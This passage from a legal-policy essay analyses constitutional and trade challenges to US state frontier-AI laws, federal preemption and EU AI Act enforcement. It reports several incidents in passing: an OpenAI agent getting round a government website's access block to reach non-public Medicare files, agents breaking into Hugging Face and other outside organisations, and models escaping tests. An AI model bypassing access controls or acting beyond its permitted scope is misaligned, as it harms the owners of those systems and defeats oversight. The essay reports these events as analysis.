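Under these cases, ineffectiveness is a real argument against a state law under the Commerce Clause, though not under rational-basis review. The cases also show that the argument requires a lot of proof. There are accident statistics for trucks, but no statistics on whether published safety frameworks prevent catastrophes. Perault and Ramaswamy assert that laws of this kind "don't meaningfully improve safety" and may make things worse by diverting staff from more routine problems. That diversion could happen, but a company challenging such a law would need evidence that it does.

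The two truck laws also imposed a burden that the AI laws so far do not. A driver from Arkansas would have had to change mudguards at the border to comply with both states' rules, while a developer can comply with all three AI laws at once. If a fourth state required safeguards that another state prohibited, Bibb would be a much better precedent for the industry.

Due process and equal protection add very little constraint. Under rational-basis review, Illinois legislators need only a conceivable reason to think that publication and audits might make large developers more careful. They could start with companies that earn more than $500 million, because they are likely to train the most capable models, and leave the rest for later. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the legislature found that "collective safety will depend in part" on the care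 developers take. A court would accept that partial contribution, since the opticians' case did not require a law to solve the whole problem.

### Laboratories in other states

A separate objection is that a state may be regulating conduct that happens entirely outside it. Arnold & Porter think states have a fairly strong legal basis for regulating AI developed, deployed or sold within their borders. A state that regulates development elsewhere will probably need to show effects within the state, and according to the memo, nobody knows how large those effects must be.

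The part of SB 315 most open to legal challenge is its treatment of models that a company uses only internally. A developer must assess the risks of this use and report them to Illinois, even if the model stays in a Texas laboratory and nobody in Illinois can buy it. The requirement to file a disclosure statement covers only models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part in this State". The sections on frameworks, audits and incident reports contain no such limit, though a court would probably require some connection with Illinois.

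Illinois could reply that internal use of a model endangers its residents, since the model could escape from the laboratory and attack computers anywhere. The state would then be using the global nature of the risk as a reason for jurisdiction, as the WTO panel did with palm oil. The same reasoning would let all 50 states regulate every frontier laboratory, and a judge who dislikes that result may ask for stronger evidence of the danger to Illinois in particular.

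California differs somewhat because many of the leading developers are there. Its legislators mostly imposed costs on companies that employ their own voters, so Justice Jackson's worry about targeting outsiders applies less. But Newsom weakened any purely local defence of SB 53 when he signed it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes him on the state's role in shaping AI policies "beyond our borders".

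Defenders of state authority, such as the Institute for Law & AI, rely on Ross, under which effects in other states don't automatically make a law invalid. The critics' papers partly support this position. The Arnold & Porter memo says that Pike claims were often hard to win before Ross and are harder now. Frazier doubts that the dormant Commerce Clause is still a viable way to strike down laws that indirectly affect people in other states, and proposes what he calls the obstruction doctrine instead.

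Under Frazier's doctrine, a state may not close off a national market, fragment a subject that needs one national rule or hinder established federal policy. He derives it from Buck v. Kuykendall (1925), in which Washington State refused a man permission to run a bus line between Seattle and Portland on the ground that the route already had enough transport. The Supreme Court ruled for the bus operator. Frazier applies this reasoning to state AI laws and local climate claims, both of which officials justify by pointing to the size of a danger that Congress has neglected. He accepts that there may be no rule at all if Congress also lacks the power to act.

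Buck is weak support for striking down a safety law. As Frazier reports, the Supreme Court objected that Washington State's main purpose was to prevent competition, not to make highways safer or preserve them. SB 315 doesn't let officials decide how many AI companies the country needs. Frazier acknowledges that he is naming the doctrine for the first time. To apply it, a judge would have to decide that frontier AI requires a single national rule even though Congress hasn't written one. The Supreme Court seems unlikely to go that far, since it recently declined to balance pork prices against animal welfare.

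### Publishing a safety plan as compelled speech

These laws are probably more vulnerable to a free speech challenge than to one under the Commerce Clause. Whether they survive depends largely on which test a court applies. The lenient Zauderer test applies if a safety framework is purely factual and uncontroversial information about the company's own product. A model's release date and the languages it supports clearly qualify. It is less clear that an assessment of whether the model could help to kill 50 people qualifies, because it involves prediction and judgment.

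The industry can cite X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought this forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A state could answer that a safety framework is more like a factory's plan for chemical leaks, because it describes a company's precautions against physical harm. California and New York would still have to explain why the public needs to see the framework when a regulator could read it in confidence.

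Under intermediate scrutiny, the state must show that its law materially advances its aim. A company could argue that a publication requirement fails this test because laboratories beyond the state's reach, including some abroad, disclose nothing. Suppose the law covers eight of the ten companies that train frontier models. Eight published plans would clearly be a material help if the aim is to let the public judge the safety of the models it uses. But if the state aims to prevent catastrophes, the plans help only if publishing them changes how companies behave, and the state would need evidence that it does.

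Readers can still learn from the eight plans even though the other two companies publish none. In Coors, by contrast, the beer label ban failed partly because brewers could convey the banned information in other ways. The missing plans would matter more if customers moved to those two companies to avoid the cost of compliance, but $5 million spread over millions of users is unlikely to cause that.

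A state will find it harder to defend a gap that it chose to leave. The revenue threshold exempts a well-funded new laboratory that trains an equally dangerous model but has little revenue so far. In the case about pregnancy clinics, California lost partly because it had exempted most of the clinics that served the same women. States would benefit from collecting evidence that few developers fit this description, or from explaining why a developer's size affects the danger.

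The Ninth Circuit may soon decide which test applies to AI disclosures. On 29 December 2025, xAI challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the trial judge applied intermediate scrutiny but refused to suspend the law, and that xAI wants the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny. California wants a more lenient test and says consumers need the information to decide what to buy. A broad ruling for xAI could endanger the publication requirements in all three frontier laws. A ruling that AB 2013 takes the company's trade secrets or is too vague would threaten them less, particularly since Illinois lets developers redact trade secrets.

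### The executive order and the task force

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It also directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, which she did in January 2026. In her memo, she complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups.

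The task force may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with federal law or is unlawful in some other way. None of these grounds depends on the law being ineffective. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws concerns the burden of complying with different rules, and it fits the frontier laws poorly so far because the three states have largely copied one another. Even if the complaint is right as policy, an executive order can't repeal a state law.

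Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that on 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to do this. Since Loper Bright, a court would decide that question independently. The theory is also hard to apply to SB 53 or SB 315, because a company can publish its safety plan without deceiving anyone, and federal law does not forbid it to do so.

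### What the lawsuits argue

The first lawsuit against a state AI law that the Justice Department joined challenged a 2024 Colorado statute on discrimination, not catastrophic risk. The statute required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. xAI sued on 9 April 2026. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, xAI argued that the law would force it to change what its chatbot Grok says, and that the law applied to any system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer was. xAI also brought a Pike claim. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) reports that xAI also made claims of vagueness and unequal treatment.

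The Justice Department joined two weeks later, but only to argue that the law violated equal protection, partly because it exempted the use of AI to increase diversity. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* points out that the department did not mention effects on other states in its complaint. The administration left out the interstate argument that the executive order had put first.

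Colorado's governor signed a narrower replacement law on 14 May. Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026) attributes the change to industry pressure and the legal challenges, although no court ruled on those challenges.

xAI sued Minnesota in July over a ban on technology that creates fake nude images. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that a judge refused to suspend the ban on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited too long, and did not discuss whether the company was likely to win. xAI appealed.

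| Challenge | Grounds | Does it depend on the law being ineffective? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI against California's training data law | Speech, taking of trade secrets, vagueness | No, though a speech test may require proof that the law works |
| xAI against Colorado | Speech, reach beyond the state, Pike, vagueness, equal protection | Partly; Pike compares the burden with the local benefit |
| Justice Department against Colorado | Equal protection | No |
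| xAI against Minnesota | Speech | No |
| Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement | Conflict with federal law | No |

None of these challengers made it a central claim that one state cannot reduce a worldwide risk. The argument would not have fit their cases, because biased hiring software and fake nude images harm identifiable people where they live. It would fit SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 much better, but nobody appears to have sued over those laws by the end of November 2026. One reason may be that the largest developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so the laws burden them relatively little. Another may be that the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

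### Preemption by Congress

Congress can override state AI laws without showing that they are ineffective or burdensome, as long as it acts within its power to regulate commerce. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In March 2026 the White House renewed the effort to limit state regulation with a legislative framework.

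In June, two House members from different parties released a draft bill that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That ban would probably have covered the states' frontier AI laws, but a state could still have regulated how a hospital or an employer uses AI.

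The leading House bill in November was the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of SB 315. The bill would preserve generally applicable law, rules for businesses that use AI and protections for children.

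On 19 November Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, much as the Clean Air Act lets states set stricter limits on factories. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which improves the proposal's chances there, but it would still need the support of the Senate and the president.

A federal floor would make the effectiveness of state laws matter again, because someone would have to decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one. A state law requiring an annual audit would probably qualify if federal law required no audit. A duty to publish one more document would be harder to defend, since a developer could argue that it protects nobody.

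## National and EU rules on frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

Congress could replace the state laws with one national rule, but it can't regulate AI development in China. Opponents of national limits on frontier AI therefore argue that rivals abroad will build the same systems anyway.

### The objection about foreign rivals

In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked JD Vance, the US vice president, whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans might then be at the mercy of Chinese AI. At a Senate hearing the same month, Senator Ted Cruz argued that the United States should beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade group, was milder in March 2026, when he welcomed the White House's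 plan for a light national standard and stressed "the urgency of advancing U.S. leadership", as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

Vance worries partly that restraint would achieve nothing, which is the futility argument, while Cruz worries that regulation would make the United States lose its lead. A rule could make a disaster less likely and still make the country lose its lead, so answering one objection doesn't answer the other.

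Supporters of national rules reply that leading countries can influence foreign companies as well as their own. Developers who are behind learn from those ahead, sometimes by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, trails American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws. If Chinese developers depend on distillation, a delay in the United States would delay them too. A jurisdiction with a large market can also set conditions for foreign companies that sell there.

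Supporters also claim that a government can hardly ask China to limit its developers while refusing to limit its own. Germany's constitutional court said much the same about emissions. The claim is plausible but hard to test. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires safety measures for models above a computing threshold, as the EU's law does. But South Korea is not the country Vance is worried about, and the similarity doesn't show that it acted because the EU had.

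### Is AI risk mixed in the way carbon is?

An AI disaster would come from a particular model trained by a particular company, so the risks from different models don't build up together the way carbon dioxide from different sources does in the atmosphere.

There are also few companies at the frontier. In the model table that the research institute Epoch AI published with its May 2026 comparison, American companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the highest scores, and Chinese companies are some way behind. A rule that covers one of these companies covers a much larger share of frontier development than the share of world emissions covered by a rule for one country's cement industry.

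The effects of frontier AI still cross borders. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on the internet by itself, was looking for figures on public medical spending in Australia. When a government website with Medicare statistics blocked its access to some of the information, the agent got around the block and reached non-public files. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI did not notify the government until 10 September. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

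Australia could not have prevented this by regulating Australian developers, so in that sense it resembles a country that suffers from other countries' emissions. But the prime minister knew which company to complain to, whereas the Torres Strait islanders could not trace the flooding of their graves to a particular emitter. A rule in California or Washington that made OpenAI control its agents better would have protected Australians directly. Frontier AI therefore fits only half of the definition of a globally mixed risk. Activity in one country can endanger another, but investigators can often trace a particular harm to its source.

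Tracing becomes harder once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then download the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and the developer can't take it back. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights secret. The value of regulating closed models depends partly on how soon open-weight models can do the same things.

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. Its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate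 network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

It isn't clear that the gap is still closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the newer GLM-5.3 trailed by 6 to 7 months on cyber tests. A few months can be a large difference in ability when the leaders are improving quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the most recent frontier models. These hacking results don't show how large the gap is for biological weapons.

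Suppose a new closed model can break into hospital computers, a rule makes its developer block criminals from using it that way, and an equally capable open-weight model appears six months later. The rule delays the danger by six months, which prevents most of the harm if hospitals can repair their systems in that time, but much less if they need two years. AISI therefore calls this gap a preparation time. It can be very short. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

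Open-weight models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. A rule against publishing weights would have drawbacks for defenders that a rule on closed models does not.

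### Five developers

If five developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that none of them would cause one is 0.99 to the fifth power, or about 95.1%. The chance of at least one disaster would therefore be about 4.9%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

Now suppose a rule covers some of the developers and halves their chance to 0.5%.

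| Scenario | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| No rule | 4.9% |
| The rule covers one developer | 4.4% |
| The rule covers three developers | 3.5% |
| It covers three, and the other two rise to 1.75% each | 4.9% |
| It covers three, and the other two rise to 2% each | 5.4% |
| It covers three, and one of the others is certain to cause a disaster | 100% |

A rule that covers three of the five developers removes about 30% of the risk, even if the other two do nothing to reduce it. If rates stay constant, the rule lowers the chance of a disaster over ten years from 39% to 30%.

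The next two rows show displacement. If customers, staff or risky projects move to the two developers outside the rule, those developers' chance of causing a disaster may rise. If it rises to 1.75% each, the increase cancels the rule's whole benefit. At 2% each, the rule increases the total risk, just as a cement rule can increase emissions by moving production to dirtier kilns. Regulators should take this form of Cruz's objection most seriously, and it depends on evidence about how much work would move.

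The last row corresponds to the fear that somebody is bound to build a disastrous system whatever anyone else does. More generally, if a rule lowers one developer's chance by an amount Δ, it lowers the total by

Δ × (the chance that none of the others causes a disaster).

If four rivals each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that none of them does is 96%, so the rule keeps nearly all its value. Even if each had a 20% chance, the figure would be 41%. The rule becomes pointless only if the rivals are very likely to cause a disaster, and people who object that China won't slow down rarely claim that.

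Under this formula, a second disaster adds nothing to the harm of the first. That makes sense for human extinction but less sense for billion-dollar cyberattacks, since ten are about ten times as bad as one. For such attacks, the relevant number is the expected count of disasters, which falls from 0.05 to 0.035 a year when the rule covers three developers. The size of that reduction doesn't depend on what the other two developers do, as with cuts in carbon dioxide.

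The result also changes if the developers don't fail independently. Suppose all five use a training method with the same hidden flaw, and each year there is a 1% chance that the flaw causes a disaster at every developer that hasn't fixed it. Fixing it at three developers leaves the yearly risk of disaster at 1%, because the flaw could still cause one at the other two. This is Hirshleifer's weakest-link case. Misuse can also be a weakest-link problem.

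### The EU AI Act in court

When the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, other governments had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. Providers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and hacking.

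These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Its powers include evaluating a model, restricting access to it, and fining its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some about safety and others about copyright.

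The Act applies to companies that sell in the EU, wherever they train their models. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the requests also went to Chinese companies. This weakens the objection about rivals, because some rivals must follow the same rule, at least for models they offer to Europeans. Publishing a model under an open licence doesn't exempt it from the duties on systemic risk.

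Nobody appears to have asked an EU court to strike down these duties. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) describes two cases before the Court of Justice, but both concern the right to an explanation of certain automated decisions under Article 86, not frontier models. The deadline for a direct action to annul the original Act expired in 2024, but a developer could still challenge a fine and argue in the same case that the duty behind it is invalid. A national court could also ask the Court of Justice to rule on whether the duty is valid. Everything that follows about the outcome of such a challenge is inferred from cases on other subjects.

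A developer that challenged the duties as disproportionate would have to show that they are manifestly inappropriate for their aim. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", so the court would probably ask about danger to Europeans from the models the Act covers, not about the worldwide risk from AI. Safety testing by three of five developers would easily pass. The Act also aims to create a single market for AI with a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and the 2026 amending regulation repeats that phrase. One set of rules for 27 countries serves the single market even if it doesn't reduce the worldwide risk.

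The developer might object to the threshold instead. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. It estimates that OpenAI used eleven times as many for GPT-5, but calls that figure speculative. Its index puts the two models less than 2 points apart. OpenAI could complain, as Arcelor did about the chemical industry, that it has duties a comparable competitor escapes.

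Arcelor requires objective criteria and regular review. Computing power is an objective criterion, and the Commission may change the threshold or designate a smaller model based on its capabilities or number of users. These powers help the EU in court only if the Commission uses them. If models with a tenth of the computing power become equally dangerous and the Commission leaves them out for years, the threshold will be much harder to defend.

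A developer could also challenge how legislators prepared the duties. The Commission published an impact assessment with its original proposal in 2021, before ChatGPT, and legislators added the rules on systemic risk during later negotiations. The AI Act is probably closer to the firearms rules, which the Court upheld without a formal impact assessment, than to the cotton subsidies, because much public research on frontier models was available by 2023.

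Challenges to particular Commission decisions may do better. In 2026 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled criteria for sustainable aircraft manufacturing in a case brought by the French company Dassault. Mondaq's *European Court of Justice Rules on Taxonomy Criteria* explains that the Commission had excluded business jets because of their emissions in flight, although the rules were about making aircraft. But PYMNTS's *Stripchat Loses EU Court Fight Over Digital Services Act Classification* reports that the same court let the Commission rely on the audience figures it had for the website at the time, even though later figures were below the legal threshold. The Stripchat ruling is likely to hurt a developer that disputes an estimate of its computing power more than the Dassault ruling helps it.

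The Commission's first difficult case may be about what the Act covers. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Article 55 mentions risks that stem from a model's development, but Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could plausibly argue that a test becomes a real-world test when it reaches a real company's computers, and the companies could plausibly answer that the exception was written for planned trials.

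### A trade complaint

China or the United States could instead complain to the WTO. A model that customers use over the internet is probably a service, so the main treaty would be the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) rather than the GATT. The GATS duties on market access and equal treatment apply only to sectors that a member has agreed to open. The agreement has exceptions for measures necessary to protect human life or health, or to maintain public order, but none for conserving natural resources.

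The best precedent is US–Gambling (2005), in which Antigua challenged American laws against online betting. The Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals but ruled against the United States under the chapeau, because another statute appeared to let American companies take bets on horse races remotely. A country that applied its AI rules to DeepSeek but not to a domestic developer would risk the same result.

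The EU's position under WTO law looks reasonably good, because the French developer Mistral has the same duties as OpenAI if its models pass the threshold. The palm oil panel's reasoning would also help, because the panel did not require a measurable effect on the whole world. The EU lost part of that case because its rules came late, but it published a voluntary code of practice for AI in July 2025, a few weeks before the duties began and a year before the Commission could enforce them. No WTO panel appears to have ruled on an AI safety law, and the losing side could still block a ruling by appealing.

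### If Congress acts

By September 2026, Congress had Senate proposals as well as the House bills. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Senators Schatz and Warner proposed a safety board in the Commerce Department and penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Even once Democrats control both houses, a bill will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

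Suppose Congress requires the largest developers to test their models for dangerous abilities before release. A developer sues, arguing that the law is irrational because a Chinese company will publish a similar model within months. Under rational-basis review, the developer would almost certainly lose, because it would have to disprove every conceivable reason for the law. Congress might have thought that a few months' delay would give hospitals time to repair their computers, that the risk is lower with three careful developers than with none, or that the law would help the president negotiate with China. No court has applied the test to a federal frontier AI law, but doing so would be a routine application of settled law.

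Schruers warned in March that an over-restrictive approach "may invite legal challenge". A challenge is more realistic against a law that lets officials block a release. Challengers could argue that Congress had given the agency too much power, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim about telephone subsidies in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025). Congress only has to give the agency an intelligible principle to follow, and preventing catastrophic harm would probably be enough.

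A free speech claim would be a greater threat to such rules, especially from a company that wants to publish its model weights. In Bernstein v. Department of Justice (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel treated the source code of encryption software as protected speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Weights are billions of numbers that hardly anyone can read, so they may not count as speech. If they do, the government would need to show that blocking publication materially reduces a real danger, and the availability of similar foreign models would seriously weaken its case.

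Even then, the government would have a useful recent precedent. In TikTok v. Garland (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that forced the app's Chinese owner to sell it or close it down in the United States. TikTok objected that other companies collected similar data about Americans. The Court assumed that free speech rules applied, but still held that the government need not address "all aspects of a problem in one fell swoop". It also gave weight to the government's predictions about national security, and a law on frontier AI would involve such predictions too. But the TikTok law dealt with a foreign government's control of an app, and judges may defer less to Congress when a law restricts an American company's own research.

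### An agency with an older statute

Without a new law, an agency has to rely on one that Congress wrote for another purpose. In 2023, President Biden's administration used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry, to make developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In January 2025, it used export controls to restrict the transfer abroad of the weights of such models. President Trump's administration abandoned both measures that year, and no court decided whether they were lawful.

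The export rule did not cover published model weights, or closed models less powerful than the best published model, presumably because there is little point in restricting a model when an adversary can download it or a better one. As open-weight models improved, the rule would automatically have stopped covering older closed models.

An agency that tried again would first have to convince a court that the old statute gives it the authority. A reporting duty fits the Defense Production Act fairly well, because the Act lets the president collect information about industry for national defence. Licensing every large model would require much broader authority, and could well fail under the major questions doctrine.

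Some statutes require a significant or unreasonable risk, while others, such as those on export controls, depend on national security. If the Benzene test applied, the agency would need to base its findings on evidence and could not simply invent a 1% chance of disaster. It could use AISI's tests, the break-in at the Medicare website and the projections of reputable scientists, and it could make cautious assumptions where those scientists disagreed. But it would have to explain how a model that can attack a simulated network becomes a significant danger to real people.

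The agency must then explain its choice. It should say which developers the rule covers, what it expects them to do differently, and why it rejected the obvious alternatives. It should also address foreign competitors. If it expects open-weight models to catch up in six months, it should say what it wants to achieve in that time. Under State Farm, an agency may not ignore an important part of the problem, and a court would surely see displacement as one.

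Finally, opponents would call the rule futile, perhaps using the EPA's arguments from 2026. Those arguments are weaker here. The EPA calculated that halving emissions from American vehicles would avoid about 1.5% of future warming. In the five-developer example, halving the risk at one company removes almost 10% of the total, and halving it at three removes about 30%. The real shares are unknown, but with so few developers at the frontier, it is hard to argue that any leading developer's share is negligible.

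Displacement is a bigger threat to an AI rule than to the vehicle standards. People don't drive more in China because American cars pollute less, but a Chinese company might gain customers if American models became slower or more restricted. How much displacement a rule would cause is a question of fact on which courts defer to agencies, so one administration could keep the rule and the next could repeal it. Each would need evidence, and there is currently little for either position.

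### Drafting a rule that expects company

Legislators can settle much of this in advance by drafting the statute carefully. The easiest part is the findings, in which Congress could record that a few companies train most frontier models, that open-weight models follow within months, and that it considers those months valuable. Such findings are unnecessary under rational-basis review but can decide the outcome of a speech case. In Turner Broadcasting v. FCC (1997), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made cable companies carry local television stations, largely because Congress had held years of hearings and drawn reasonable predictions from them. But findings don't bind the courts. In United States v. Morrison (2000), the Court struck down part of a law on violence against women despite extensive evidence that such violence affects the economy.

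A contribution standard would do more to stop the futility argument. An AI statute could make a requirement lawful if the agency reasonably expects it to reduce the risk from the developers it covers, even if other developers, at home or abroad, still create risk. It could also state whether benefits to people in other countries count. If Congress wants a minimum contribution, it should define one, because lawyers have argued for almost twenty years about how much is enough to "contribute" under the Clean Air Act. For example, a threshold of 1% of the computing power used for frontier training worldwide would be crude but clear.

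Such a clause shouldn't tell the agency to ignore displacement, because a rule that drives work elsewhere could make the world more dangerous. The statute could instead put the burden of proof on whoever claims that work will move. A company that says its customers will go to a Chinese competitor is better placed than the agency to show how many have gone.

Congress could also explicitly permit the agency to act in steps. Courts usually allow that anyway, but the statute could say what the steps lead toward, which the EPA failed to do in the ethanol case. A statute might let the agency begin with the largest closed models, require it to decide about open-weight models within two years, and allow it to add smaller models that prove equally capable. The power to add smaller models would let the agency respond if dangerous uses moved below the computing threshold.

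Review clauses matter more for AI than for most industries. The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised a federal proposal to freeze state rules for three years, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A threshold fixed in 2026 could be useless by 2028. But a hostile administration could use a review to repeal the rule as pointless. Congress can reduce that danger by listing what each review must examine, such as how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier and which incidents have been reported since the last review. It can also require the agency to consider a stricter rule before abandoning the existing one.

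A statute can make some of its limits depend on what rival countries do. Before the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen, the EU promised to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. An AI law could similarly set a basic duty to test models, whatever China does, and add stricter limits on training when the president certifies that China has adopted equivalent ones. The offer would give Chinese negotiators a reason to ask their own government for something in return. The EU never moved to 30%, so such an offer may go unanswered.
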